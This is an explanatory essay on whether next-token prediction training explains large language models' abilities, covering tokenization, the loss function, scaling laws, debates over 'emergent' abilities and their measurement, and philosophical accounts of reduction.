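# Does next-token training explain what large language models can do?

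## How language models are trained and which abilities surprised people

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers build one mainly by pretraining, in which they run a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, through the network and adjust it to give higher probability to the pieces that actually came next. This procedure isn't specifically designed to teach translation, arithmetic or programming, but the resulting models can do all three to some degree. Many researchers had not expected this, and people have argued ever since about how much the training procedure explains. The best-known position in that argument is that a model "only predicts the next word".

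### Tokens, probabilities and generation

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before it reaches the network. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from very small units and merges the sequences that occur most often, so the splits depend on frequency rather than grammar. A frequent word gets its own token, and a rare name is split into several.

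Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The developers had to stop the merging procedure from wasting separate entries on "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They also kept all 256 single bytes in the vocabulary, so GPT-2 can assign a probability to any string, including misspellings and nonsense.

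With such a vocabulary, the network outputs a list of 50,257 probabilities that add up to one. After "She poured the milk into the", most of the probability might go to "glass", "bowl" and "jug", with very little left for everything else. To produce text, a program picks one token from the list, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. The rule for picking is separate from the network. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw.

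Producing a document one token at a time loses nothing in statistical terms, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. As Cao and Vempala (2025) note in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, any distribution over whole documents can therefore be written as a distribution over next tokens.

### The loss, and what training changes

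The training objective of pretraining is to make a single number small. That number is the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, x_t is the token at position t, and q is the probability the network gave that token after processing the ones before it. The loss is the negative log-probability of each token, averaged over all positions.

Suppose the text reads "She poured the milk into the glass", and the network gave "glass" a probability of 0.5. The penalty for that position is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 using natural logarithms. If the network had given "glass" a probability of only 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.61, more than six times as much. The penalty is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

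Researchers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Two tokens with the probabilities above have an average loss of 2.65, which gives a perplexity of about 14. This means the network did as well as if it had faced 14 equally likely options each time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text on which GPT-2 had scored 35.8.

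The formula uses only the probability of the actual next token. It has no term for whether a sentence is true or useful, or for any particular task.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. For each batch of text, the training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then moves every weight a tiny step in the better direction. It repeats this with the next batch. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, or about 100,000 rounds. Training changes only the weights, and nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about France by hand.

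People say "it predicts the next word" about the training objective, the trained network and the text, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the three. The objective is the formula above, which is used during training. Once the developers freeze the weights, the system doesn't compute a loss when a user types a question. The trained network is the set of weights together with the computation they carry out on an input (its mechanism). The formula scores the probabilities this computation produces but doesn't specify how the network should reach them. The text is a series of draws from the network's distributions, and the same network produces different text under a different decoding rule.

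Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly distinguishes the pretraining objective from the deployed product, and the learned distribution from any single sample of it. For example, Lin attributes the familiar voice of chat assistants to defaults such as low-temperature decoding and long, cautious system prompts (standing instructions that a company places before the user's text), which are not part of the model itself.

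Pretraining produces a base model, and most models in commercial use then go through further training, called post-training. Companies fine-tune the base model on instructions paired with good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs based on human preferences or another score. "Reasoning" models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than just filtering the base model's output.

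### Where the objective came from

The idea predates any computer that could make much use of it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated written English as a source that emits symbols one after another, with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols, and he used this model to generate imitations of English. Letters drawn with equal probability gave gibberish. When he made each letter depend on the two before it, he got pronounceable non-words such as "GROCID" and "PONDENOME". When he chose each word by what tends to follow the previous one, he got a passage containing "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon observed that his samples had reasonably good structure over about twice the range that the statistics covered, and he concluded that a complex enough process of this kind could represent such a source satisfactorily.

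Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, giving the correct letter after each miss. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%, and most of the errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. From experiments like this, Shannon estimated the entropy of English, which is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach, at about one bit per letter, compared with 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols (the alphabet and the space) were equally likely.

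Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon used a single subject, which puts his estimate of 1.3 bits per character in doubt. The estimate is still a rough benchmark for human prediction. GPT-2 reached 0.98 bits per character on text8, a standard collection of cleaned Wikipedia text, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different texts.

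Radford and colleagues credit the modern form of the objective, the product of conditional probabilities, to Jelinek and Mercer in 1980 and to Bengio and co-authors in 2003. Bengio's group computed the probabilities with a neural network. Later recurrent networks processed a text in order and had to compress all the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. The Transformer, a 2017 design that underlies today's language models, processes all positions of a training text in parallel, which made it practical to train on enormous datasets. It also changed what people trained on, since the text itself contains the next token and developers could use web text without paying anyone to label it.

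OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with more than a hundred times as many weights and essentially the same objective.

### What people did not expect

Radford and colleagues, who developed GPT-2, wrote that its performance on translation "was surprising to us". They had deliberately removed web pages in other languages from its training data, and a language detector later found only about 10 megabytes of French, some 500 times less than earlier work on translation without paired texts had commonly used. To test GPT-2, they gave it a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and the French version, and then a new sentence and an equals sign. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations,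 GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, which was better than several systems built for the purpose but far below the best of them, at 33.5.

The remaining French offers part of an explanation, because some of it appeared next to its own translation. One article, for example, quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" but likes the French "parfum" somewhat better. GPT-3 had more to learn from, since 7% of its training text was not in English. It could translate, but its ability was uneven. With 64 example pairs in the prompt, it scored 39.2 from French into English but only 21.0 into Romanian, where the best specialised system scored 38.5.

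Worked examples in the prompt mattered for much more than translation. Brown and colleagues use the term in-context learning for a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. One task they tested was LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 often failed by choosing words that could continue the sentence but not end it, since nothing in the passage marked the gap as the final word. When Brown and colleagues put several completed passages before the question, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, but the smallest model in the series did almost 20% worse.

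In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues call this a "surprising ability" because the model learns from the examples "without being explicitly pretrained to learn". "Learning" may be too strong a word, because Brown and colleagues left open whether a model acquires a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training, a difference they considered important.

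The clearest forecast on record of what language models can do concerns arithmetic. In *Climbing towards NLU*, a position paper on whether a system can learn meaning from text alone, Bender and Koller (2020) had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times, and judged the problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". Two months before the paper came out at a conference in July 2020, Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3, which had had only pretraining, could do arithmetic when given a few solved examples in the prompt. It was reliable on two-digit addition and subtraction, usually right with three digits, and correct a significant fraction of the time with four and five. The next model down, with 13 billion weights, did far worse, though researchers dispute whether such jumps with scale are genuine. The forecast failed almost at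 once, but this doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, because a model might add correctly and still lack what they mean by understanding.

Bisk and co-authors, whom Brown and colleagues quote, had doubted the method more generally. They looked at the small gains on LAMBADA from doubling a model's size and wrote that expanding hardware and data further "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 8 points above the previous record on that test without being given any examples.

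Programming was another ability that surprised people, although the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers concentrated on ordinary language. The web contains a lot of source code, and training applies the same loss to code as to other text. By 2024, 63% of professional developers were using AI tools, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

Not everyone was surprised. Radford and colleagues had speculated that a large enough model would begin to perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing so would help it predict that text. They took some inspiration from an earlier model that had learned to translate names while being trained to write Wikipedia articles. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it also predicted that performance would rise with more computing power and data. But nobody seems to have predicted which abilities would appear, how good they would be, or which would stay missing. GPT-3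 could add three-digit numbers, yet when asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rephrasing the question several ways did not help.

Leaked test answers explain little of GPT-2's test performance. Radford and colleagues searched its training data for eight-word sequences from common test sets and found an average overlap of 3.2%. When they dropped every LAMBADA question with any overlap, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. The check was less clear-cut for GPT-3 because a bug had left some test material in the training data. Brown and colleagues found a minimal effect on most datasets and marked or withheld results on the few where it might have inflated the scores. Matching word sequences catches only near-verbatim copies, so it would miss a paraphrase.

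Later models went far beyond GPT-2's shaky French. In a July 2026 survey, Keller and Eisenmann report that models' gold-medal-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, surprised mathematicians. Lin describes 2026 systems that use a model's output as commands to databases and other software, then add the results to the prompt for the next step. Models of this generation have had much post-training, including reinforcement learning, so their successes are weaker evidence of what next-token prediction can do by itself than GPT-3's cruder successes are.

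Keller and Eisenmann write that researchers "fail to predict" many abilities "from the objective, training data, and model architecture alone". The objective fits on one line, and its developers had written it down before any of these abilities appeared.

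## What "emergent" means and whether the sudden jumps are real

Researchers often call the unexpected abilities of language models "emergent". Most of them don't mean that no account of the training could ever explain these abilities, though the word can suggest it. Some mean only that a line on a graph rises steeply. The senses of the word differ in what they imply a reductive explanation cannot do. A reductive explanation shows how a system's behaviour follows from simpler parts, rules or pressures.

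Definitions of "emergent" all start from novelty but disagree about what else the word implies. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, defines a property as emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts don't. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, but a gold atom isn't. By this standard, nearly everything a language model does is emergent, because no single weight can translate French or add two numbers. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability, irreducibility or sudden change is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

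### Four senses of the word

Strong emergence means that the higher-level facts don't follow from the lower-level ones, even in principle. The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic statement in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation, and thought it could work out the microscopic structure of ammonia but could not predict its smell. Broad suspected that much of chemistry was like this. Two years later, Heitler and London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate the bond in a hydrogen molecule, and chemistry has been a poor example of strong emergence since. David Chalmers used the same definition in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006) and argued that consciousness is the one clear case.

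The outputs of a language model can't be strongly emergent. The weights and the input fix the probabilities, and anyone with enough time could calculate them by hand. The weights follow from their starting values, the training text, its order and the rule for updating them. Someone could still argue that a model's experiences, if it has any, don't follow from these facts, but that claim is about consciousness and doesn't affect whether the model can add three-digit numbers.

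Mark Bedau defined a milder notion in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale pattern is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. Patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, are the usual example. A reductive explanation of such a pattern exists, but it is as long as the process it explains. (Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for facts that are merely unexpected given the rules.) Pretraining seems to fit Bedau's definition in one respect, since nobody knows how to find the weights of a trained model except by training it. Some facts about the model are still easy to predict before training.

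Physicists and complexity scientists usually mean something else by "emergent". In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws of physics, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the rest of science. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell turn this idea into a criterion. They say a system shows emergence when a few high-level variables are enough to predict its behaviour and the low-level detail no longer matters. In one of their examples, a physicist can predict how a fluid flows from bulk properties such as pressure and total mass, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Emergence in this coarse-grained sense means only that the lowest level isn't always the useful one for explanation. The high-level theory may still be derivable from the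 low-level one, and nothing has to happen suddenly.

The most common sense of "emergent" in machine learning comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper concludes that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Whether an ability is emergent in this jump sense depends on which models people have trained, how they measured the ability and how they extrapolated. A better forecasting method could remove an ability from the list without any change to the models. Somebody could therefore still find a complete reductive explanation for an ability that appeared in a jump.

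Krakauer and colleagues also found papers that use "emergent" for any ability the developers had not explicitly trained. GPT-2's poor French would count as emergent under that definition. Used this way, the word describes what the developers intended and doesn't rule out any explanation of the ability.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The jump claim attracted attention partly because the loss is so predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large set of Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers. When data was plentiful, the loss followed a simple curve:

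L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights and N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. A hundredfold increase, roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, multiplies it by about 0.70. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amounts of data and computation, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They could change the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

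The curve can't continue to zero, because even a perfect predictor couldn't predict everything people write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a floor to the formula: L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C can stand for model size, data or computation. The floor, L∞, corresponds to the entropy that Shannon tried to estimate with his guessing experiments.

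These scaling laws are the kind of shortcut that Bedau's definition rules out, because a developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model without training it. So the loss isn't weakly emergent, even if the weights are.

Some individual abilities appeared to improve suddenly as models grew. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3. Accuracy was about 1% or lower in models with up to 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Every version with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, when guessing would give 25%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

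Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's loss and its specific abilities to predicting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than individual days. The loss is an average over all the text in the test set, and addition problems make up a tiny part of that text. A model could go from failing at addition to doing it well with almost no change in the average. This explains how the loss can fall smoothly while an ability improves suddenly, but not why any particular ability does so.

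Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities from several families of models. The size at which an ability appeared depended on the model family as well as the task. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion weights, while Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower these thresholds.

One of their cases bears directly on arguments from the training objective. GPT-3 failed to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues reasonably suggested that this might come from the network's design or the next-token objective, and they proposed training a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later scored above chance on the same test without that design change and while still trained to predict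 the next token.

### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^5, which is the average score when researchers give no partial credit. If they count wrong tokens instead, the average is 5(1 − p).

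| Probability that each token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose an exam answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model whose chance of getting each token right rises from 0.2 to 0.5 has learned a great deal, but its exam score rises only from 0.03% to 3%. The next improvement, from 0.5 to 0.8, adds 30 percentage points. Someone who looked only at scores for whole answers would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

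The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so the chance of getting all five tokens right is e^(−5 × loss). If the loss on these tokens falls smoothly with model size, whole-answer accuracy also rises smoothly, but steeply.

The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's addition look less strange. If an answer consisted of three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. That is still a large improvement, but the middle model now looks clearly better than the small one. This is only a rough guide, because a forgotten carry can spoil several digits at once. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

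Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When the researchers scored only fully correct answers, the curves for longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved gradually. They also generated more test questions, because a model that succeeds once in 3,000 attempts will probably score zero on a test of 1,000 questions. On the larger tests, even the small models scored above chance.

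Multiple-choice exams need a separate explanation because the answer may be a single letter. The scoring rule checks only whether the right option has the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.33 and a wrong one 0.34. A slightly larger model might reverse the two figures, raising the score on that question from zero to one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this rule and exact answer matching accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

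They also produced a jump deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once.

None of this shows that real jumps can't occur. Schaeffer and colleagues say so and claim only that the jumps reported earlier may be a mirage. Their argument also depends on the loss on the answer tokens falling smoothly. Kaplan's scaling law doesn't guarantee that, because it describes the average loss over all text, which can fall smoothly even when the loss on a small part of the text doesn't.

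Wei and colleagues had raised the concern about measurement a year earlier. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even in small models whose scores hadn't risen. But they couldn't predict from this at what size the scores would rise, and they thought a lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occurred on classification tasks. Wei later reconsidered the objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* and did not find it convincing.

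The right measure also depends on what it is for. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but it is out by 7,000. Someone who needs the sum cares about the chance of a fully correct answer, which does rise steeply. Edit distance is better for finding out whether a small model is making progress. Smooth improvement in edit distance doesn't make the steep rise in fully correct answers an illusion, because the two measures track different things.

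### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Later experiments tested whether jumps remain when the scoring gives credit for partial success. Du and co-authors (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, tested them repeatedly during training on twelve tasks, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Berti and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of school mathematics problems stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then climbed. Models of all three sizes followed much the same curve. On the two exams, the rise also appeared under scoring rules based on the probability of the right answer, including the Brier score.

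Plotting abilities against loss ties them more closely to the training objective than plotting them against size does, because the loss is what pretraining reduces. A small model trained for longer can reach the same loss as a large one trained for less time. But the result is still a correlation, and it doesn't explain why mathematical ability begins to improve at one loss rather than another.

The relation can also fail to hold when the training texts change. Elhady and co-authors (2025) took Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English, and continued its pretraining in Basque. They trained one version on Basque alone and the other on Basque with 20% English. According to Berti and colleagues, the two versions ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but in experiments with Basque, Arabic and Indonesian, such pairs differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice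 tests. The Basque-only version had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. So a loss threshold measured on one mix of texts may not apply to another.

Part of what looks like an effect of size may be luck. Zhao and co-authors (2026) trained between 200 and 250 small Transformers at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Near the critical size, most networks had either learned the task or failed, with few in between, a pattern Berti and colleagues describe as bimodal. The share of successes rose gradually with size. But most developers train only one large model of each size. If the chance of success is 20% at one size and 70% at the next, a developer will quite often see a failure followed by a success and report a sudden ability.

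The two groups remained when Zhao and co-authors used a continuous measure, so scoring didn't create them. The jump was real for any single network, even though the population as a whole changed gradually. The evidence for larger language models is less direct, because training a frontier model hundreds of times would cost too much. The researchers instead took two existing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each, and continued pretraining from 80 seeds.

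Gu and co-authors (2025) found a jump in the loss itself. They mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text and measured how many of the facts a model learned. According to Berti and colleagues, a model below a certain size, or with too small a share of biographies in its training text, learned almost none of them, even after thousands of exposures to each fact. Above the threshold, it learned them quickly. Gu and co-authors propose that a model has limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it reduces the loss most. As long as learning common patterns in web text reduces the loss more, almost no capacity goes to the biographies. Once the model is large enough, the biographies become the best use of the remaining capacity, and the model learns them.

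This explains a jump reductively, starting from the training objective. It also shows that an abrupt change can be roughly predictable, although the jump sense of "emergent" combines abruptness with unpredictability. Gu and co-authors can say roughly where the change will occur because the frequency a fact needs to be learned falls as a power of the model's size. They found the same relation for knowledge taken from Wikipedia, but nobody has shown that arithmetic or translation appears for the same reason.

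Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. The curves rose and fell in waves. But a leaderboard mixes many families of models, and if each family jumps at a different size, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did on arithmetic, pooling them would blur the jumps. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a threshold shared by all models than against a jump within one family.

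### One ability behind many

Lu and co-authors asked whether the many reported emergent abilities are separate abilities. Most of the reported jumps came from tests that put worked examples in the prompt. A larger model might do better on all of these tests because it is better at using the examples, which is called in-context learning.

Lu and co-authors tested four families of models on 22 tasks, with and without examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues report that without examples, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a quiz on Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and co-authors concluded that in-context learning accounts for the apparent jumps, and that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions improves its scores without giving it a real ability to reason.

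If they are right, dozens of surprising abilities reduce to one, which leaves much less to explain. But Xie and co-authors had already called that one ability surprising, and its causes still need explaining. The argument also assumes that examples give the model an ability. An example may only clarify which task the user wants, in which case a failure without examples shows that the question was unclear.

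Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu's result holds for newer systems, citing high scores in mathematics and science from models such as OpenAI's o3. Post-training may account for much of those scores, though. Lu's result is best taken as a finding about the models of its time.

### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

If jump emergence is a failure of forecasting, we can test it by making forecasts. Several groups have tried, and each found a different reason why simple extrapolation fails.

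Hu and co-authors (2023) attributed the sudden jumps to tests too coarse to measure very low success rates. Their method, PassUntil, keeps drawing answers from a model until one is correct, so it can distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from zero. This gave them a usable trend for small models that would fail ordinary tests completely. But their largest model had only 2.4 billion weights, which is below the size at which most of the famous jumps occurred.

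Chen and co-authors (2024) first predicted the loss from the amount of computation, which is fairly easy with the scaling laws, and then predicted the test score from the loss. Berti and colleagues report that the relative error of these forecasts was about 5% for a model with 7 billion weights and 10% for one with 13 billion. Snell and co-authors (2024) instead fine-tuned small models on the task of interest. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear at a smaller model size, and they used the size of this shift to estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning. The method worked for models up to four times larger than those they had tested, so it can help in planning the next model but can't forecast several generations ahead.

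Averages can also hide a trend. Wu and Lo (2024) grouped the questions in a test by difficulty and found that, as models grew, scores on hard questions fell before they rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. For a while the two patterns cancelled out and the overall score stayed flat. It then rose sharply once both groups were improving. Someone who plotted the groups separately could predict the rise.

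Multiple-choice tests add a complication, which Schaeffer and a different group of co-authors examined in 2024. Predicting whether a model will pick the right option requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too, and these don't follow a simple trend. The pretraining loss contains little information about them because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

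OpenAI claimed in its GPT-4 report (2023) that it had predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth as much computation. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't disclose its method and conceded that some abilities remained unpredictable. On the evidence so far, researchers can forecast a known ability over a modest increase in model size if they already have a test for it. None of these methods identifies abilities that nobody has thought to test.

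### The demand for evidence from inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues think that a curve of test scores, whether smooth or steep, can't show whether an ability is emergent. They call an ability emergent only if the network has reorganised itself so that a few high-level variables explain what it does. They compare a sudden rise in scores to a computer program that doesn't work until someone adds the final loop, which is an abrupt improvement but not emergence.

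This demand rests on a contrast between two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, complex behaviour comes from many simple parts following simple rules. Water molecules, for example, are all alike and form ice without anyone adjusting them one at a time. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as an organism, an economy or a language model, the complexity comes largely from a rich environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's weights individually in response to a huge amount of human writing, so when the model does something impressive, the structure may have come from the text rather than from the interaction of the parts.

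Krakauer and colleagues say that knowledge-in systems can still be emergent, but that the claim needs more support. They ask for some of five signs: a simpler description that becomes possible as the system grows, a phase change that calls for a new description, compressed representations that the system uses, a small set of building blocks that encode regularities, and success on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Checking for most of these requires examining the network's internals. A model that had stored thousands of separate sums could get the same score on a short test as one that had learned to carry digits, but only the second would have the kind of organisation they mean.

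They also question the comparison with physical phase transitions. An experimenter can freeze water by changing one quantity, its temperature, whereas "scale" combines the number of weights with an enormous and varied body of text. Plotting abilities against loss, as Du and co-authors did, at least uses a single number, but loss results from training, and an experimenter can't set it directly.

The evidence they accept so far is suggestive but incomplete. Their best candidates include a language model whose loss dropped when it acquired an internal representation of syntax, and a model that seemed to represent the Othello board after training on the game's moves. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard in their survey and say that most of the 137 abilities Wei catalogued have not yet been tested against it.

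Krakauer and colleagues write that "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent" if extensive training has programmed it, but their definition doesn't support this. It requires a compact high-level description, which training can produce. Their own examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking birds and the visual system, which evolution and learning have shaped just as thoroughly. Their point about the training text is harder to answer. The more information about the world the text contains, the less surprising it is that a model trained on it acquires abilities, and the more of the explanation has to come from the data instead of the one-line objective.

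### Whether the word explains anything

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, complained that people use "emergence" as if it were an explanation. Calling intelligence an emergent product of neurons, for example, gives no mechanism and no basis for predictions, yet people are satisfied with it as an account of how intelligence works. Yudkowsky suggested deleting the word, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence loses any meaning. He had no objection to saying that one thing arises from another if a specific explanation of how it does so follows.

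His complaint applies most clearly to the jump sense of "emergent". "Addition emerged at 13 billion weights" is a useful report of a measurement, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on web text can add. Wei and colleagues themselves wrote that there were few compelling explanations of why abilities appear as they do.

Strong emergence is different because it is a definite claim that no derivation exists, and deleting the word would remove that claim. The claim may be false, as it was for chemical bonds. It also isn't an explanation, and anyone who accepts it has given up on finding a reductive one. Weak emergence is also a claim that could be wrong, since a mathematician might find a shortcut that replaces the simulation. But it doesn't explain why the simulation produces one pattern rather than another.

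The coarse-grained sense of "emergent" works best, provided that someone supplies the details. Fluid dynamics explains the flow of water because it names its variables and gives equations that connect them. Someone who says that a language model's arithmetic is emergent in this sense similarly needs to identify internal variables for the digits and the carry, and give evidence that they determine the answer. The claim is open to Yudkowsky's objection until those details are available, and then the details explain the arithmetic whether or not anyone calls it emergent. For example, the capacity account that Gu and co-authors give of the biographies in their study explains just as much without the word.

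## What it takes for a training objective to explain an ability

In their account of the biographies, Gu and co-authors start from the loss and predict which facts a model of a given size will learn. Philosophers of science have long asked something similar of reductive explanations. Ernest Nagel set the classic standard in the 1940s by arguing that all reductions in science could take the form of logical deductions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* recounts.

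### Deriving one theory from another

*Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* gives the textbook account of reduction, which has two conditions. Each concept in the theory being reduced must be paired with a concept in the more basic theory that applies to exactly the same things. The laws of the theory being reduced must then follow from the laws of the more basic theory together with these pairings, which philosophers call bridge laws.

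The behaviour of gases is the usual example. Thermodynamics relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a thin gas by PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. If a physicist treats the gas as N tiny particles bouncing off the walls of a container, Newton's laws give PV = (2/3)NE, where E is the average kinetic energy of a particle. Temperature is not a quantity in Newton's laws, so a bridge law, E = (3/2)kT, is needed to relate it to kinetic energy. Substituting the bridge law into the second equation gives the first.

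This derivation needs more than laws and a bridge. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, points out that the pressure also depends on facts about the container, which are accidental as far as mechanics is concerned. Newton's laws don't imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion by themselves either. To derive Kepler's laws even approximately, an astronomer has to add that the sun is much heavier than the planets and that all the bodies are far apart. People still count both cases as successful reductions.

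Deriving an ability from the training objective also requires extra facts. The loss formula implies nothing about arithmetic, since a developer could apply it to texts that contain no numbers. To derive addition, one has to specify what the training text contains, how large the network is and how long training lasts. Adding these premises is legitimate, but they then become part of the explanation. The objective may explain the ability only in the sense that Newton's laws explain the orbit of Mars, where much of the explanation comes from facts about the solar system.

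### When the higher-level explanation is better

A square peg slightly less than an inch across will go through a square hole an inch wide, but not through a round hole of the same width. Putnam (1973), in *Reductionism and the nature of psychology*, granted that someone might deduce this from a description of the peg and board as systems of elementary particles, but denied that the deduction would explain it. The explanation is that the peg and board are rigid and the peg's diagonal, about 1.4 inches, is longer than the round hole is wide. The particle description contains so much irrelevant detail that it obscures these facts.

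Lugg replies that one could call the particle account an explanation, though not a revealing one. He also argues that reduction requires only derivation, so a reduction could succeed without explaining anything in Putnam's sense. This defends reduction but does little to help someone understand why the peg got stuck.

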